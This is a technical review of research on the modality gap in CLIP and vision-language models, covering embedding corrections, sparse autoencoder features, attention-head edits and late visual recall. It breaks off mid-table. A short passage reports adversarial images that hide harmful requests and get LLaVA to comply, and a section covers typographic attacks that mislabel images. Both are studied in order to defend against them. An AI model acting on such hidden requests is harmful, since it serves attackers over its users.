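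Rescaling lowered mean recall from 0.851 to 0.707 compared with the original embeddings. To repair this, Sharma and Saxena divide by a different power of the candidate's length. If $N_q$ and $N_c$ are the lengths of the query and the candidate after projection, the new score is

$$\frac{q_\perp\cdot c_\perp}{N_q\,N_c^{\,1-\gamma}},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{|\bar\beta_x|}{|\bar\beta_t|\,\bar S}$$

for an image query, where $\bar S$ is the average cosine of matching pairs after projection and rescaling. For a text query, the two averages trade places. A $\gamma$ of 0 means full rescaling, and a $\gamma$ of 1 means that candidates keep their projected lengths. The formula gives the best value fairly well. Over the 16 configurations, its rank correlation with the exponent that worked best on the half used for estimation was 0.93.

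With this exponent, recall rose to 0.844, recovering 95.4% of the loss. But $\gamma$ is always above 1, so the formula does more than cancel the rescaling. For small deviations, the extra power multiplies out to almost exactly $\bar\beta_x r_t$, the term that projection had removed. The repair therefore approximately restores the original scores, and recall is still slightly lower than with the unmodified embeddings. This supports the explanation of the damage, but there is no reason to use the repair for standard retrieval alone.

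The small average loss from mean-centering may hide larger effects in each direction of search. *TowerBridge* (2026) reports a test with CLIP ViT-B/16 on Flickr30k, using one caption per image. After mean-centering, the right photograph ranked first for 73.7% of captions, up from 71.0%, but the right caption ranked first for 69.1% of photographs, down from 73.2%. For a website where people search for pictures by typing, the correction would have improved results, even though the average across both directions fell slightly.

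### The near-zero baseline in mixed retrieval

In their main test of mixed retrieval, Sharma and Saxena put images and texts from Flickr30k or COCO into one pool and varied the share of each. The original embeddings scored 0.0002 out of 1 on NDCG@10. Projection raised this to 0.216 and full mean-centering to 0.242. Removing a random direction did not change the score, and removing the direction with the next-largest variation gave only 0.0013, so the gain depends on removing the gap direction specifically.

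The baseline is near zero because only the matching item from the other modality counts as correct. For a text query, the correct answer is its photograph, and every other text in the pool counts as wrong, even another good description of the same scene. Because of the gap, texts fill the first ten places, so the score is almost zero. A person searching such a pool might be happy with some of those texts.

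MixBench, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built for GR-CLIP, is a less extreme test because its documents can be images, texts or both. The score on MixBench rose from 0.454 to 0.661 with projection and to 0.689 with mean-centering. The improvement is large in both tests, but the more extreme test's baseline of 0.0002 makes uncorrected CLIP look much worse than it would be in ordinary use.

The corrected rankings also still show modality bias. In the pools of images and texts, a measure of how strongly one modality dominates the rankings fell only from 0.9999 to about 0.80 with projection and 0.82 with mean-centering. Images and texts remained distinguishable after mean-centering in 21 of the 23 combinations of encoder and dataset. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the two modalities still differ after their centroids coincide.

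Projection preserved the order of items within each modality better than mean-centering did (a rank correlation of 0.90 with the original order, compared with 0.80), but it lowered recall in standard retrieval by five times as much. On these figures, mean-centering is the better compromise for a search engine that handles both standard and mixed searches. The engine could also store the original embeddings and center them only for mixed searches, which would avoid the loss in standard retrieval.

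### Predictions for a model outside the study

To test whether their account holds for other models, Sharma and Saxena applied it to OpenCLIP ConvNeXt-Base-W, which they hadn't used while developing the account. Its image encoder is a convolutional network instead of a transformer. They derived their predictions from the geometry of the model's embeddings and fixed them before looking at its results.

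Ten of the 12 predictions about whether performance would rise or fall, covering four corrections on three tasks, were right. All seven individual quantities that were also predicted moved in the predicted direction, but only one fell within its predicted interval. The full predicted ranking of the corrections was right for one of the three tasks.

The failed intervals aren't very surprising, since the study's confidence intervals reflect differences between random splits of the data, not between models. The 10 correct signs are harder to judge because all four corrections hurt standard retrieval and helped mixed retrieval in the earlier models. Copying those signs might have worked as well without any geometry. So the results give a reasonable idea of whether a correction will help a new model on a given task, but not of how large the effect will be or which correction will be best.

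### Medical images combined with text

Some tasks use an image and a text together as input, such as detecting eye disease from a photograph of the retina and the patient's data. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* tested whether the gap matters for such tasks. The researchers joined each image embedding to its text embedding and trained a linear classifier on the result, using embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP and two models trained on medical data, BioMedCLIP and MedSigLIP.

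The experiments used four medical datasets (chest X-rays, skin lesions and two sets of retina photographs) and four general ones, including recipes and fake news. The medical embeddings were much more tightly packed than the general ones. The average of CLIP's image embeddings had a length of 0.986 on one retina dataset and 0.691 on a set of everyday photographs; a length of 1 would mean that all images have the same embedding.

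Before training the classifiers, the researchers moved the two modalities towards each other in ten steps, until the centroids coincided, and rescaled the embeddings. Closing part of the gap improved results on all datasets, and CLIP and SigLIP gained more on medical data than the medical models did. Closing it completely sometimes gave slightly lower scores than closing part of it, mostly for the medical models on retina photographs. The paper plots these changes without giving their size. Its conclusion calls closing the gap "always desirable", which is stronger than the abstract's statement that full closure is not always optimal.

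The researchers attribute the dips to losing information that only one modality has. The shift can't cause this loss, because a constant offset is reversible. It remains reversible after rescaling because the offset here is shorter than the sphere's radius.

It is also doubtful that the gains come from bringing the modalities together. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ and intercept $b$ receives $x-s$ instead of $x$, its output is

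$$w\cdot(x-s)+b=w\cdot x+(b-w\cdot s).$$

A linear classifier normally learns an intercept, which can cancel the shift completely, so any real change must come from the rescaling or from the way training proceeds. When embeddings are tightly packed, moving them closer to the centre and rescaling them can spread them out, which helps a classifier learn from them in a limited number of steps. Centring and stretching each modality separately, without moving one towards the other, would test this explanation.

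### Gap size and accuracy across 30 encoder pairs

The studies above change the gap of a finished model. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) let the gap vary as a side effect of the model's design. They paired each of five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) with each of six text encoders (3 to 145 million). They trained all 30 pairs from scratch on CC12M and again on the smaller CC3M, then measured average performance on 30 zero-shot classification and retrieval tasks.

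On CC12M, performance peaked with a small or medium text encoder for every image encoder except the largest. The decline after the peak was sometimes modest. An image encoder with 86 million parameters averaged 38.4% with a text encoder of 37 million parameters and 37.6% with one of 145 million, over three training runs each.

On COCO, the gap mostly kept shrinking as the encoders grew, even where performance was already falling. It widened slightly only when the two largest image encoders were paired with very large text encoders, and one of those two was the one image encoder whose performance didn't decline. The paper describes the gap curve as roughly falling in one place and as U-shaped in another. Char and colleagues conclude that gap size may not be enough to explain zero-shot performance.

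Two other measurements together predicted performance much better. One is alignment, the average squared distance between an image and its own caption, and the other is how evenly the image embeddings spread over the sphere. A formula combining them explained 81% of the variation between models on COCO and 88% on Flickr30k when tested on models not used to fit it. No single measurement explained as much as half of the variation.

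Alignment is the average squared distance between images and their captions, which equals the squared length of the gap vector plus a pair-specific part. Larger text encoders generally made alignment worse, especially with small image encoders. Where the gap also shrank, the pair-specific part must have grown by more than the gap's part fell, so images moved further from their own captions on average even as the centroids moved closer together. Subtracting a constant vector from the embeddings can't reduce the pair-specific part.

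Char and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, because the larger text encoders fit the training captions better and new captions worse. They doubled the text encoder's weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, and left the image encoder's unchanged. For the four image encoders that had performed worse with the largest text encoder, average performance rose by 1.7 to 2.7 points, and alignment also improved. They caution that the decline could shrink or disappear with more training data than the 10.9 million pairs in their copy of CC12M.

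## Tracing failures to features and attention heads in CLIP, 2023 to 2026

Subtracting a constant vector moves every embedding the same way, so it can't fix errors that depend on what a picture shows. Researchers have split CLIP's embeddings into features and its image encoder into attention heads to find where those errors come from. In a few cases, they then edited the part they thought caused the error.

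### What sparse autoencoders find

As a formula, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of an embedding $x$ is

$$x\approx\sum_k a_k d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $a_k$ is its activation, which is never negative and is zero for almost all features. A feature "fires" when its activation is above zero.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained autoencoders on COCO embeddings from four models, including CLIP and SigLIP. For each feature, they divided its average activation on images by the sum of its average activations on images and on texts. The result is 1 for a feature that activates only on images and 0 for one that activates only on texts. In all four models, almost every feature scored close to 0 or 1.

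An image-only feature and a text-only feature can still connect the two modalities if they fire for matching pairs and point in similar directions. The paper's Bridge Score multiplies these two quantities:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[a_i^{\text{image}}\,a_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

Adding up $B_{ij}$ over all pairs of features gives the average similarity between the reconstructions of matching images and texts, so each $B_{ij}$ is that pair's contribution to the similarity. Many of the single-modality features were also nearly at right angles to the directions that separate images from texts, so they mostly carry content rather than just marking the modality.

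Rarely used features are a poor basis for an edit because they vary between training runs. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP2 embeddings with different random seeds, the average similarity between matched features was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 of 4,096 features that accounted for about 99% of all activation.

### Whether the split comes from the model or the autoencoder

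An autoencoder might learn single-modality features even if the model represents a concept the same way in both modalities. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the embedding $u+s$ and its caption has $u-s$, where $u$ stands for "dog" and $s$ is half the gap vector. An autoencoder could learn $u$, $s$ and $-s$ as separate features and use two of them for each input, or it could learn $u+s$ and $u-s$ and use only one. Both reconstruct the embeddings perfectly, so reconstruction alone can't distinguish them, but the second is sparser and has no shared feature. The gain in sparsity would be small for real inputs because they contain many concepts.

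*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) confirms that good reconstruction isn't enough for matching images to texts. For CLIP ViT-L/14 on COCO, a shared autoencoder and a pair of separate ones had nearly the same reconstruction scores, 0.119 and 0.117. When features replaced embeddings in image-to-text search, the shared autoencoder's three scores ranged from 18.2 to 41.8, while those of the separate autoencoders were all 0.2 or lower. This is unsurprising, since nothing makes the tenth feature of one autoencoder correspond to the tenth feature of the other.

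In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested how training affects the features an autoencoder finds by adding a small penalty that encourages matching images and texts to use the same features. On artificial data with known shared features, an ordinary autoencoder recovered the pattern of feature use with a score of only 0.29, which shows that it can miss shared features that exist. The penalty raised the score to 0.52. When the artificial concepts had different directions in the two modalities, both versions scored about 0.82, so the penalty didn't seem to create false shared features.

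They then trained both versions on one million embeddings from each of six models. Each table cell shows the result for the ordinary autoencoder first and the one with the penalty second. The third column is the image-text alignment due to shared features divided by the alignment due to single-modality features.

| Model | Variance explained | Shared ÷ single-modality | Recall lost without single-modality features |
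|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.859, 0.837 | 0.33, 4.23 | 0.224, 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.793, 0.787 | 1.57, 4.09 | 0.039, 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.754, 0.742 | 4.07, 16.02 | 0.037, 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.755, 0.747 | 8.74, 16.58 | 0.001, 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.788, 0.784 | 1.37, 2.18 | 0.023, 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.884, 0.885 | 0.71, 1.48 | 0.007, −0.006 |

The penalty hardly changed reconstruction but made shared features much more important. The ratio in the third column rose more than tenfold in CLIP ViT-B/32 and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in the other models, although the paper reports a more than tenfold rise across models.

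Some single-modality features remained even with the penalty, and a few of them had very high activations and acted like constant offsets. Removing all the single-modality features nearly closed the gap, including differences that remain after the centroids coincide. Removing only the few embedding dimensions identified in *Two Effects, One Trigger* doesn't achieve this. According to the paper, removing the single-modality features doesn't harm performance, but CLIP ViT-B/32's recall fell by 0.125. All these edits were made to the autoencoder's reconstructions, not to the original embeddings.

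Two other papers suggest that the split isn't inevitable. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that if a set of features split by modality exists, so does an unsplit set with better alignment. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparsity into CLIP's training and finds that most features fire for both modalities. So although the offset between images and texts is a property of the original models, the number of single-modality features depends heavily on how researchers train the autoencoder.

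### The Modality Dominance Score

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, want to use the differences between modalities instead of removing them. Their Modality Dominance Score measures how strongly a feature responds to images compared with texts. For feature $d$ and $M$ matching pairs, it is

$$R(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|x_i^{(d)}|}{|x_i^{(d)}|+|y_i^{(d)}|}$$

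where $x_i^{(d)}$ is the feature's value for image $i$ and $y_i^{(d)}$ its value for the matching text. A pair with values of 0.06 for the image and 0.02 for the text contributes 0.75. Features can be CLIP's own embedding dimensions or the features of an autoencoder.

A feature counts as image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average over all features, and as text-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation below. The rest count as cross-modal. Because the cut-offs depend on the average, a model in which every feature responds more to images than to text could still have "text-dominant" features.

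To check the labels, Yan and colleagues set groups of dimensions in CLIP ViT-H/14 to zero and trained classifiers on what remained. Removing the 426 image-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, while removing 426 random ones lowered it to 75.7%. Removing the 554 text-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on texts from 71.3% to 68.3%, while removing random ones lowered it to 69.3%. In both cases, removing the labeled dimensions lowered accuracy by only about one point more than removing random ones.

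The group sizes also leave just 44 of the 1,024 dimensions as cross-modal, although the paper calls cross-modal features the majority. The cut-off can't be one standard deviation. If 554 scores were more than one standard deviation below the average and 426 were more than one above, the spread of the scores would have to be larger than their own standard deviation.

### Edits for gender and image generation

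In their gender experiment, Yan and colleagues used autoencoder features of photographs and captions of men and women. They removed image-dominant features from the photographs and text-dominant features from the captions, then checked whether each result was closer to a male or a female example. The change was 17.65% for female photographs and 5.64% for male ones, compared with 7.27% for female captions and 28.67% for male ones. They conclude that CLIP stores femininity mainly in visual features and masculinity mainly in textual ones.

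An earlier version, *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), includes a comparison with random features. For photographs, the score for the original gender fell from 0.834 to 0.785 without image-dominant features and to 0.815 without random ones. For captions, it fell from 0.709 to 0.639 without text-dominant features and to 0.699 without random ones. The selected features therefore matter more than random ones, but the comparison doesn't give separate results for men and women.

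These overall falls of 4.9 and 7.0 points are smaller than the corresponding changes for either men or women. If both genders' scores had fallen, their average couldn't have fallen by less than both, so one gender's score probably rose, unless the measures differ. The edit may simply have pushed inputs towards that gender. According to the abstract, the edit reduces bias, but the experiment measures how well gender can still be recognised, not whether the model treats men and women more equally.

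The researchers also tested the labels on adversarial images. They hid harmful requests in a landscape photograph and showed it to LLaVA, which complied 73.3% of the time. They then adjusted the photograph so that some of its CLIP features matched those of a harmless one. Compliance fell to 24.9% when they matched text-dominant features, 54.3% with random features and 62.7% with image-dominant ones. This supports the labels better than the classification test did, though the defence has to adjust each image separately.

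For image generation, the researchers gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "Please draw an animal" and mixed in features from a picture of a horse. Text-dominant features produced a recognisable horse without the original background, while image-dominant features brought in textures and, at high weights, distortions. The evidence is a set of example pictures, and the paper describes some of them inconsistently. It says in one place that text-dominant features gave similar results whether the reference was a sketch or an oil painting, and in another that the results took on the style of each reference.

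### Matching colours to objects

CLIP is bad at telling "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere". *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on three sets of computer-generated two-object scenes. The model picked the right caption over the swapped one 50 to 58% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

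Either the embeddings don't record which colour belongs to which object, or cosine similarity fails to use that information. To find out which, the researchers trained linear probes to predict a given object's colour from the image or text embedding alone. Accuracy on new combinations was 95 to 99% for images and 99 to 100% for texts.

The paper compares these figures with random guessing among all colours, which is right 12 or 25% of the time. That baseline is too low. In the simplest scenes, each of two objects has one of eight colours, and both may have the same one. A probe that knew which colours were present but not where they belonged would be right in

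$$\tfrac18+\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac12\approx56\%$$

of cases. The researchers also trained encoders from scratch to name the colours without linking them to objects. Probes on those reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. CLIP's 96% and 100% on the same scenes are still clearly higher, but the margin for texts is much smaller than the paper's baseline suggests. In scenes with up to ten objects, accuracy for images fell to about 60%, so in crowded pictures the image embedding itself may be part of the problem.

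The fix, called LABCLIP, multiplies each text embedding by a matrix $A$ before comparing it with an image:

$$\text{score}=x\cdot(Ay)$$

The matrix starts as the identity, so it initially changes nothing, and both encoders stay frozen. Training adjusts the matrix so that real captions score higher than other captions and copies of the real ones with swapped words. In the generated scenes, accuracy on new combinations rose to 94–97%. Because the matrix can use only what the embeddings already contain, this is good evidence that much of the failure comes from how the embeddings are compared.

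The next table shows results on real photographs with CLIP ViT-B/32. ARO and SugarCrepe test whether a model scores a correct caption above a subtly wrong one. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP that other researchers fine-tuned on COCO with swapped captions.

| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP, trained on COCO | LABCLIP, trained on CC3M | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes (ARO) | 63% | 69% | 68% | 71% |
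| Relations (ARO) | 63% | 82% | 78% | 81% |
| Swapped words (SugarCrepe) | 62% | 74% | 68% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 57% | 63% | 63% |
| ImageNet | 56% | 46% | 51% | 53% |

The gain on attributes, the task closest to the original failure, was only five or six points. Without swapped captions in training, the matrix scored 64% on attributes and 59% on relations, so nearly all the improvement on ARO depends on those captions. Training on COCO also lowered the ImageNet score by ten points. Since the image embeddings don't change, a system could keep the original text embeddings for classification and use the matrix only for queries about several objects.

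The matrix's accuracy also depends on which objects appear in its training data. In the main tests, a brown cube could have appeared in training, but the full two-object scene was new. When brown cubes never appeared in training, accuracy was 1.29%, compared with 0.25% for a fully fine-tuned CLIP.

The modality gap seems to have little to do with this repair. The gap shrank on COCO and two of the three sets of generated scenes, but on the third set it grew slightly while accuracy still rose from 58% to 95%.

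### Removing background cues

An image transformer adds the outputs of its attention heads together. Before rescaling, CLIP's image embedding is therefore a sum of one contribution $c_h$ from each head $h$, plus a remainder $r$ from the other parts of the network. The score for a class with prototype $t$ splits in the same way:

$$x\cdot t=\sum_h c_h\cdot t+r\cdot t$$

If a head responds to water in the background, its term can raise the score for "waterbird" whatever bird is in the picture. Setting $c_h$ to zero removes this direct effect without any training.

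*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) uses this sum to describe each head with short texts that match its contributions, such as "Image with a seagull". These descriptions suggest which heads to remove, and removing them tests whether they cause an error. The researchers did this on Waterbirds, the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds that Zhang and colleagues used to test classifiers with text. Zeroing the heads tied to the background weakened the link between background and predicted class. For two sizes of CLIP, the researchers report results separately for each combination of bird and background, so that a gain for one group can't hide a loss for another.

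The edit doesn't remove the head's indirect effects, because later layers still receive the head's output. Someone also has to know which cue is misleading. A head that responds to water causes errors with waterbirds on land but helps the model recognise lakes, so removing it wouldn't suit every use of the model.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) extends the approach to three model sizes and sorts heads by whether they represent the bird, the background, or both. On Waterbirds, most heads in the first group matched descriptions of species. That makes it easier to choose which heads to remove, but removing heads that represent both also removes some information about the bird.

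### Switching off heads that read text

Writing "truck" on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP label it a truck. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced these typographic attacks to a small number of attention heads.

CLIP's image transformer has one position for each image patch, plus a class token whose final activation becomes the image embedding. The researchers trained probes on the class token after each layer, using photographs with a wrong label written on them. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the written word appeared suddenly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, probes identified the word more than 99% of the time.

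Next, they looked for heads that move this information into the class token. They added text near the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the picture fell on the text:

$$T_h=\sum_{\text{images}}\frac{\text{attention to patches with text}}{\text{attention to all patches}}$$

A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average. Probe accuracy jumped only after these heads.

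High attention doesn't prove that a head affects the answer, so the researchers changed the attention directly. The more they shifted the selected heads' attention from the picture to the class token, the less often CLIP chose the written label. Reducing attention to the class token had the opposite effect. Together with the probes, this is strong evidence that the attack works through these heads.

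To build the defence, they started with the highest-scoring head and worked down the list:

1. Set the head's contribution to the class token to zero.
2. Skip the head if this doesn't improve accuracy on photographs with misleading text.
3. Stop if accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by one percentage point or more from the original model's, or after ten skipped heads in a row.

The final selection never included more than 10.1% of a model's heads. Accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, rose by up to 22 points for photographs with misleading text and fell by less than one point for photographs without it.

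Because the method picks heads for their effect on ImageNet-100, results on other datasets are more informative. Accuracy also rose by up to 31 points on three sets of real photographs with misleading text and on altered pictures of food and aircraft. The tests covered five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG. On ordinary images, accuracy nearly always stayed within one point of the original. The largest losses were 1.74 points on aircraft and 1.17 on food, both for ViT-L. The researchers also report that the method made a model for diagnosing skin lesions much more resistant to these attacks.

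*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) looks for the heads without labels, then redirects their attention in the same way instead of deleting their output.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't measure the loss of reading ability, because recognising food or aircraft rarely requires reading. Searching for street signs, product packaging or scanned pages often depends on it. In Li and colleagues' search tests, CLIP had to find documents from screenshots of their text, and a model with these heads switched off would probably do much worse. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models for uses where manipulation through text is a bigger risk than losing the ability to read it.

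## Late use of visual information in models that generate text, 2024 to 2026

Hua and colleagues measured the accuracy gap between modalities with TokenSwap, which replaces words in four-option exam questions with pictures.

### How much accuracy falls when pictures replace words

Gemini-3-Flash had the smallest gap, at 4.2 percentage points, and InternVL2-8B had the largest, at 47.4. InternVL2-8B's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, lost an average of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the other models.

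A small gap between text and picture scores doesn't always mean good results with pictures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.6% with pictures and Gemini-3-Flash scored 88.4%, but Claude had the larger gap because its lead was even greater on text. LLaVA-OV-0.5B lost only 16.2 points while the much larger LLaVA-OV-72B lost 45.8, because the small model's score had already fallen to the level of guessing and could hardly drop further.

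The size of the gaps also depends on which model the researchers used to filter the questions. They kept only questions that Gemini-2.0-Flash could answer from the text. When they filtered with GPT-5-mini instead, Gemini-3-Flash's gap rose to 7.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's to 8.1. The order of the nine models they retested stayed the same, but Gemini-3-Flash's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.4.

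Reasoning models differ from the others in age, size and training data, so the two averages don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Two pairs of Qwen3-VL models give a closer comparison. The gap was 18.4 points for the ordinary 4B model and 10.9 for its reasoning version. For the 8B models, it was 21.1 and 12.0 respectively. Asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't reliably narrow the gap, which grew by about three points for the 4B model and shrank by a similar amount for the 8B model. Ten times as much training compute was associated with a gap only 2.8 points smaller.

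### Training on sentences that contain pictures

Hua and colleagues reduced the gap by changing the training data, without analysing the models' activations. They took 116,722 written requests from an existing dataset, replaced some of the words with pictures, and left the answers unchanged. They added these examples to the usual picture-and-question data for Qwen2-VL-7B.

The gap was 23.2 points after ordinary training, without any extra data, and 16.7 after this training, an improvement of 6.5 points. Training on the same requests as plain text widened the gap to 26.8 points. Comparing the two kinds of extra data isolates the effect of the pictures but overstates the improvement over ordinary training. InternVL3-8B improved by a similar amount with a smaller version of the data. Its accuracy with pictures rose from 43.8% to 51.8%, and its accuracy on text hardly changed. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores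 on three standard image benchmarks also stayed about the same.

The gain carried over from natural pictures to pictures of words, but not the other way. Training on natural pictures raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy at reading pictures of single words from 90.0% to 92.0%. Training on pictures of words raised that accuracy to 92.7% but slightly lowered accuracy on natural pictures, from 44.7% to 43.9%.

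### Why the formulas for CLIP don't carry over

In CLIP, a shift changes a dot product, and the dot product is the model's output. In a generative model, a shifted visual token still has to pass through the whole language model. Suppose researchers add the same vector $s$ to every visual token. In an attention head, a later word with query vector $q$ attends to visual token $h_j$ in proportion to $\exp(q\cdot Kh_j)$, where $K$ is a learned matrix. Leaving aside normalisation and position, the shift gives

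$$\exp\big(q\cdot K(h_j+s)\big)=\exp(q\cdot Ks)\,\exp(q\cdot Kh_j).$$

The factor $\exp(q\cdot Ks)$ is the same for every visual token, so the head divides its attention among the parts of the picture as before, but attends more or less to the picture as a whole relative to the text. The factor depends on $q$ and $K$, so it differs between words and between heads. The shift also changes the information that the head copies, and the next layers process the result with non-linear functions. The shift therefore need not give each answer a fixed bonus like the one for CLIP's classes.

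Hua and colleagues point out that generative models learn to predict the next token, whereas CLIP's loss explicitly aligns images with text. The distance between the image and text centroids is therefore not directly linked to what a generative model learns to do.

However, visual tokens start out with low average similarity to word embeddings. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 10,000 visual tokens from each of three LLaVA models, taken just after the adapter, with the language model's word embeddings. The average absolute cosine similarity was only 0.06 to 0.08. But a visual token for a cat could match the word "cat" perfectly and still have a low average, because most words have nothing to do with cats. Comparing word embeddings with one another would show how low the average normally is.

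### When visual tokens begin to resemble text

In the earlier paper *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) followed visual tokens through the layers of a language model. They connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2B and trained only a linear adapter between them. Because the language model didn't change, they could analyse it with sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on its text activations.

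At each layer, the researchers checked how well the autoencoder could reconstruct the visual tokens and how many features it needed. They also had GPT-4o judge whether the description of any of the three most active features matched something in the picture. Reconstruction was poor in the early layers. All three measures levelled off around layer 18 of 26, where visual tokens activated a few features with fitting descriptions. The researchers conclude that visual tokens align with the model's language features only in its middle-to-late layers.

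The autoencoders were trained on text, so a large error in an early layer shows that visual tokens don't look like text there, though they may still contain the same information in another form. The language model was also frozen, so its early layers couldn't adapt to images as they can in most current models. The resulting model was usable but weak, answering 39.6% of the questions in the image benchmark GQA correctly, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

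### Facts that the model recalls from a name but not a picture

*Too Late to Recall* applies this idea to factual questions. Earlier research had found that language models retrieve facts about a person or place at the position of its name, using the feed-forward networks in their early layers (the part of each layer that processes each position separately). If a question mentions the Perito Moreno Glacier, these layers can supply "Argentina". But if the model sees a photograph and recognises the glacier only in its middle layers, the layers that would have retrieved the country have already run.

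The researchers tested 14 models on questions about pictures from Wikipedia. They first asked each model to name what the picture showed and dropped the question if the name was wrong, so the remaining errors came from recalling the fact. For models built on an existing language model, they asked that original language model the text version of the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 14 models, with and without a request to reason in writing first.

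| Model | Text | Picture | Text, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse with pictures, though four of those 11 lost only two to four points. LLaVA models lost the most. Some of their loss may come from how the researchers measured it, because training on pictures changes the language model inside LLaVA and may make it forget facts. Asking the finished LLaVA model the same questions in text would separate the effect of forgetting from that of late recognition.

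Venhoff and colleagues looked for the layers involved by adding noise to the name or the picture and estimating how much each part of each layer mattered to the answer. When given a name, the models relied on the early layers at the name and the later layers at the last position. When given a picture, the three LLaVA models used only the later layers, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both the early and later layers, as they did with text.

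Probes showed the same difference. In the LLaVA models, they could identify the pictured object well only from the middle-to-late layers, while in the other two they did well at every layer. The probes read the activations at the words of the question, so they show when information about the object reaches those words, which may be later than when the visual tokens first contain it.

In the strongest test, the researchers copied the early feed-forward outputs for the entity's name from the original language model into LLaVA. On questions that only the original model had answered correctly, this recovered 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when the same outputs were copied to random positions. This gap may overstate how much the position matters, because the researchers chose the position by estimating where the copy would push LLaVA most towards the original model's answer. That answer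 was always right on these questions, so the choice used information that wouldn't be available for a new question. The method also needs the entity's name in text, so it is more useful for diagnosis than as a fix.

### Naming the object first

Reasoning in writing lets a model use its early layers again, because a name it has written, such as "Perito Moreno Glacier", goes through those layers as ordinary text. This may explain why the reasoning prompt in *Too Late to Recall* helped most models more with pictures than with text, while the step-by-step prompts in TokenSwap had mixed effects. Venhoff and colleagues told the models to describe the picture and identify the entity before answering, while Hua and colleagues only asked for a step-by-step solution.

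Late recognition can't explain the whole improvement, though. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points with pictures even though it already recognised objects in its early layers. It ended eight points above its text score, which suggests that the prompt helped in other ways. The picture prompt also included instructions for slightly longer reasoning than the text prompt.

In a newer model, late recognition seems to account for few of the errors. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 500 questions from each of two benchmarks about pictured entities. The model named the entity for 35% and 47% of the questions but answered only 6% and 11% correctly from the picture. Putting the name in the question raised accuracy to only 8% and 14%, so the model lacked most of the facts even when it was given the name. Accuracy rose to 15% and 22% when the researchers linked the picture to a database and gave the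 model stored facts about the entity.

### Copying late activations back into earlier layers

If visual tokens resemble text only in late layers, it might help to move their activations from those layers to earlier ones, a technique called back-patching. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had used it on text-only models for questions that require two facts in sequence, where a model may retrieve the first fact in too late a layer to retrieve the second.

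Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared how three models solve the same five tasks from text and from pictures. For each version of a task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and neurons that reproduces most of the model's performance. The text and picture circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. Even so, the researchers could exchange the parts that process the question or produce the answer with little loss. When they exchanged the parts that process the picture or its text equivalent, the circuits did no better than with random components. They concluded that the accuracy gap between text and pictures comes mainly from how the models process the picture.

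They then compared visual tokens with the tokens of the matching text at each layer and found that the two became more similar with depth. For back-patching, they ran the model once and saved the visual tokens' activations from one, three or five neighbouring layers. They then ran it again, replacing the visual tokens' activations at earlier layers with the saved ones.

Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 points, which closed about 32% of the gap to text. The table gives the gain in points for four of the tasks, with the original gap in brackets. A negative gap means the model did better with pictures.

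| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 4.2 (8.4) | 1.3 (−16.8) | 2.9 (15.9) |
| Colour of an object by position | 0.6 (12.6) | 4.0 (−3.2) | 1.5 (30.1) |
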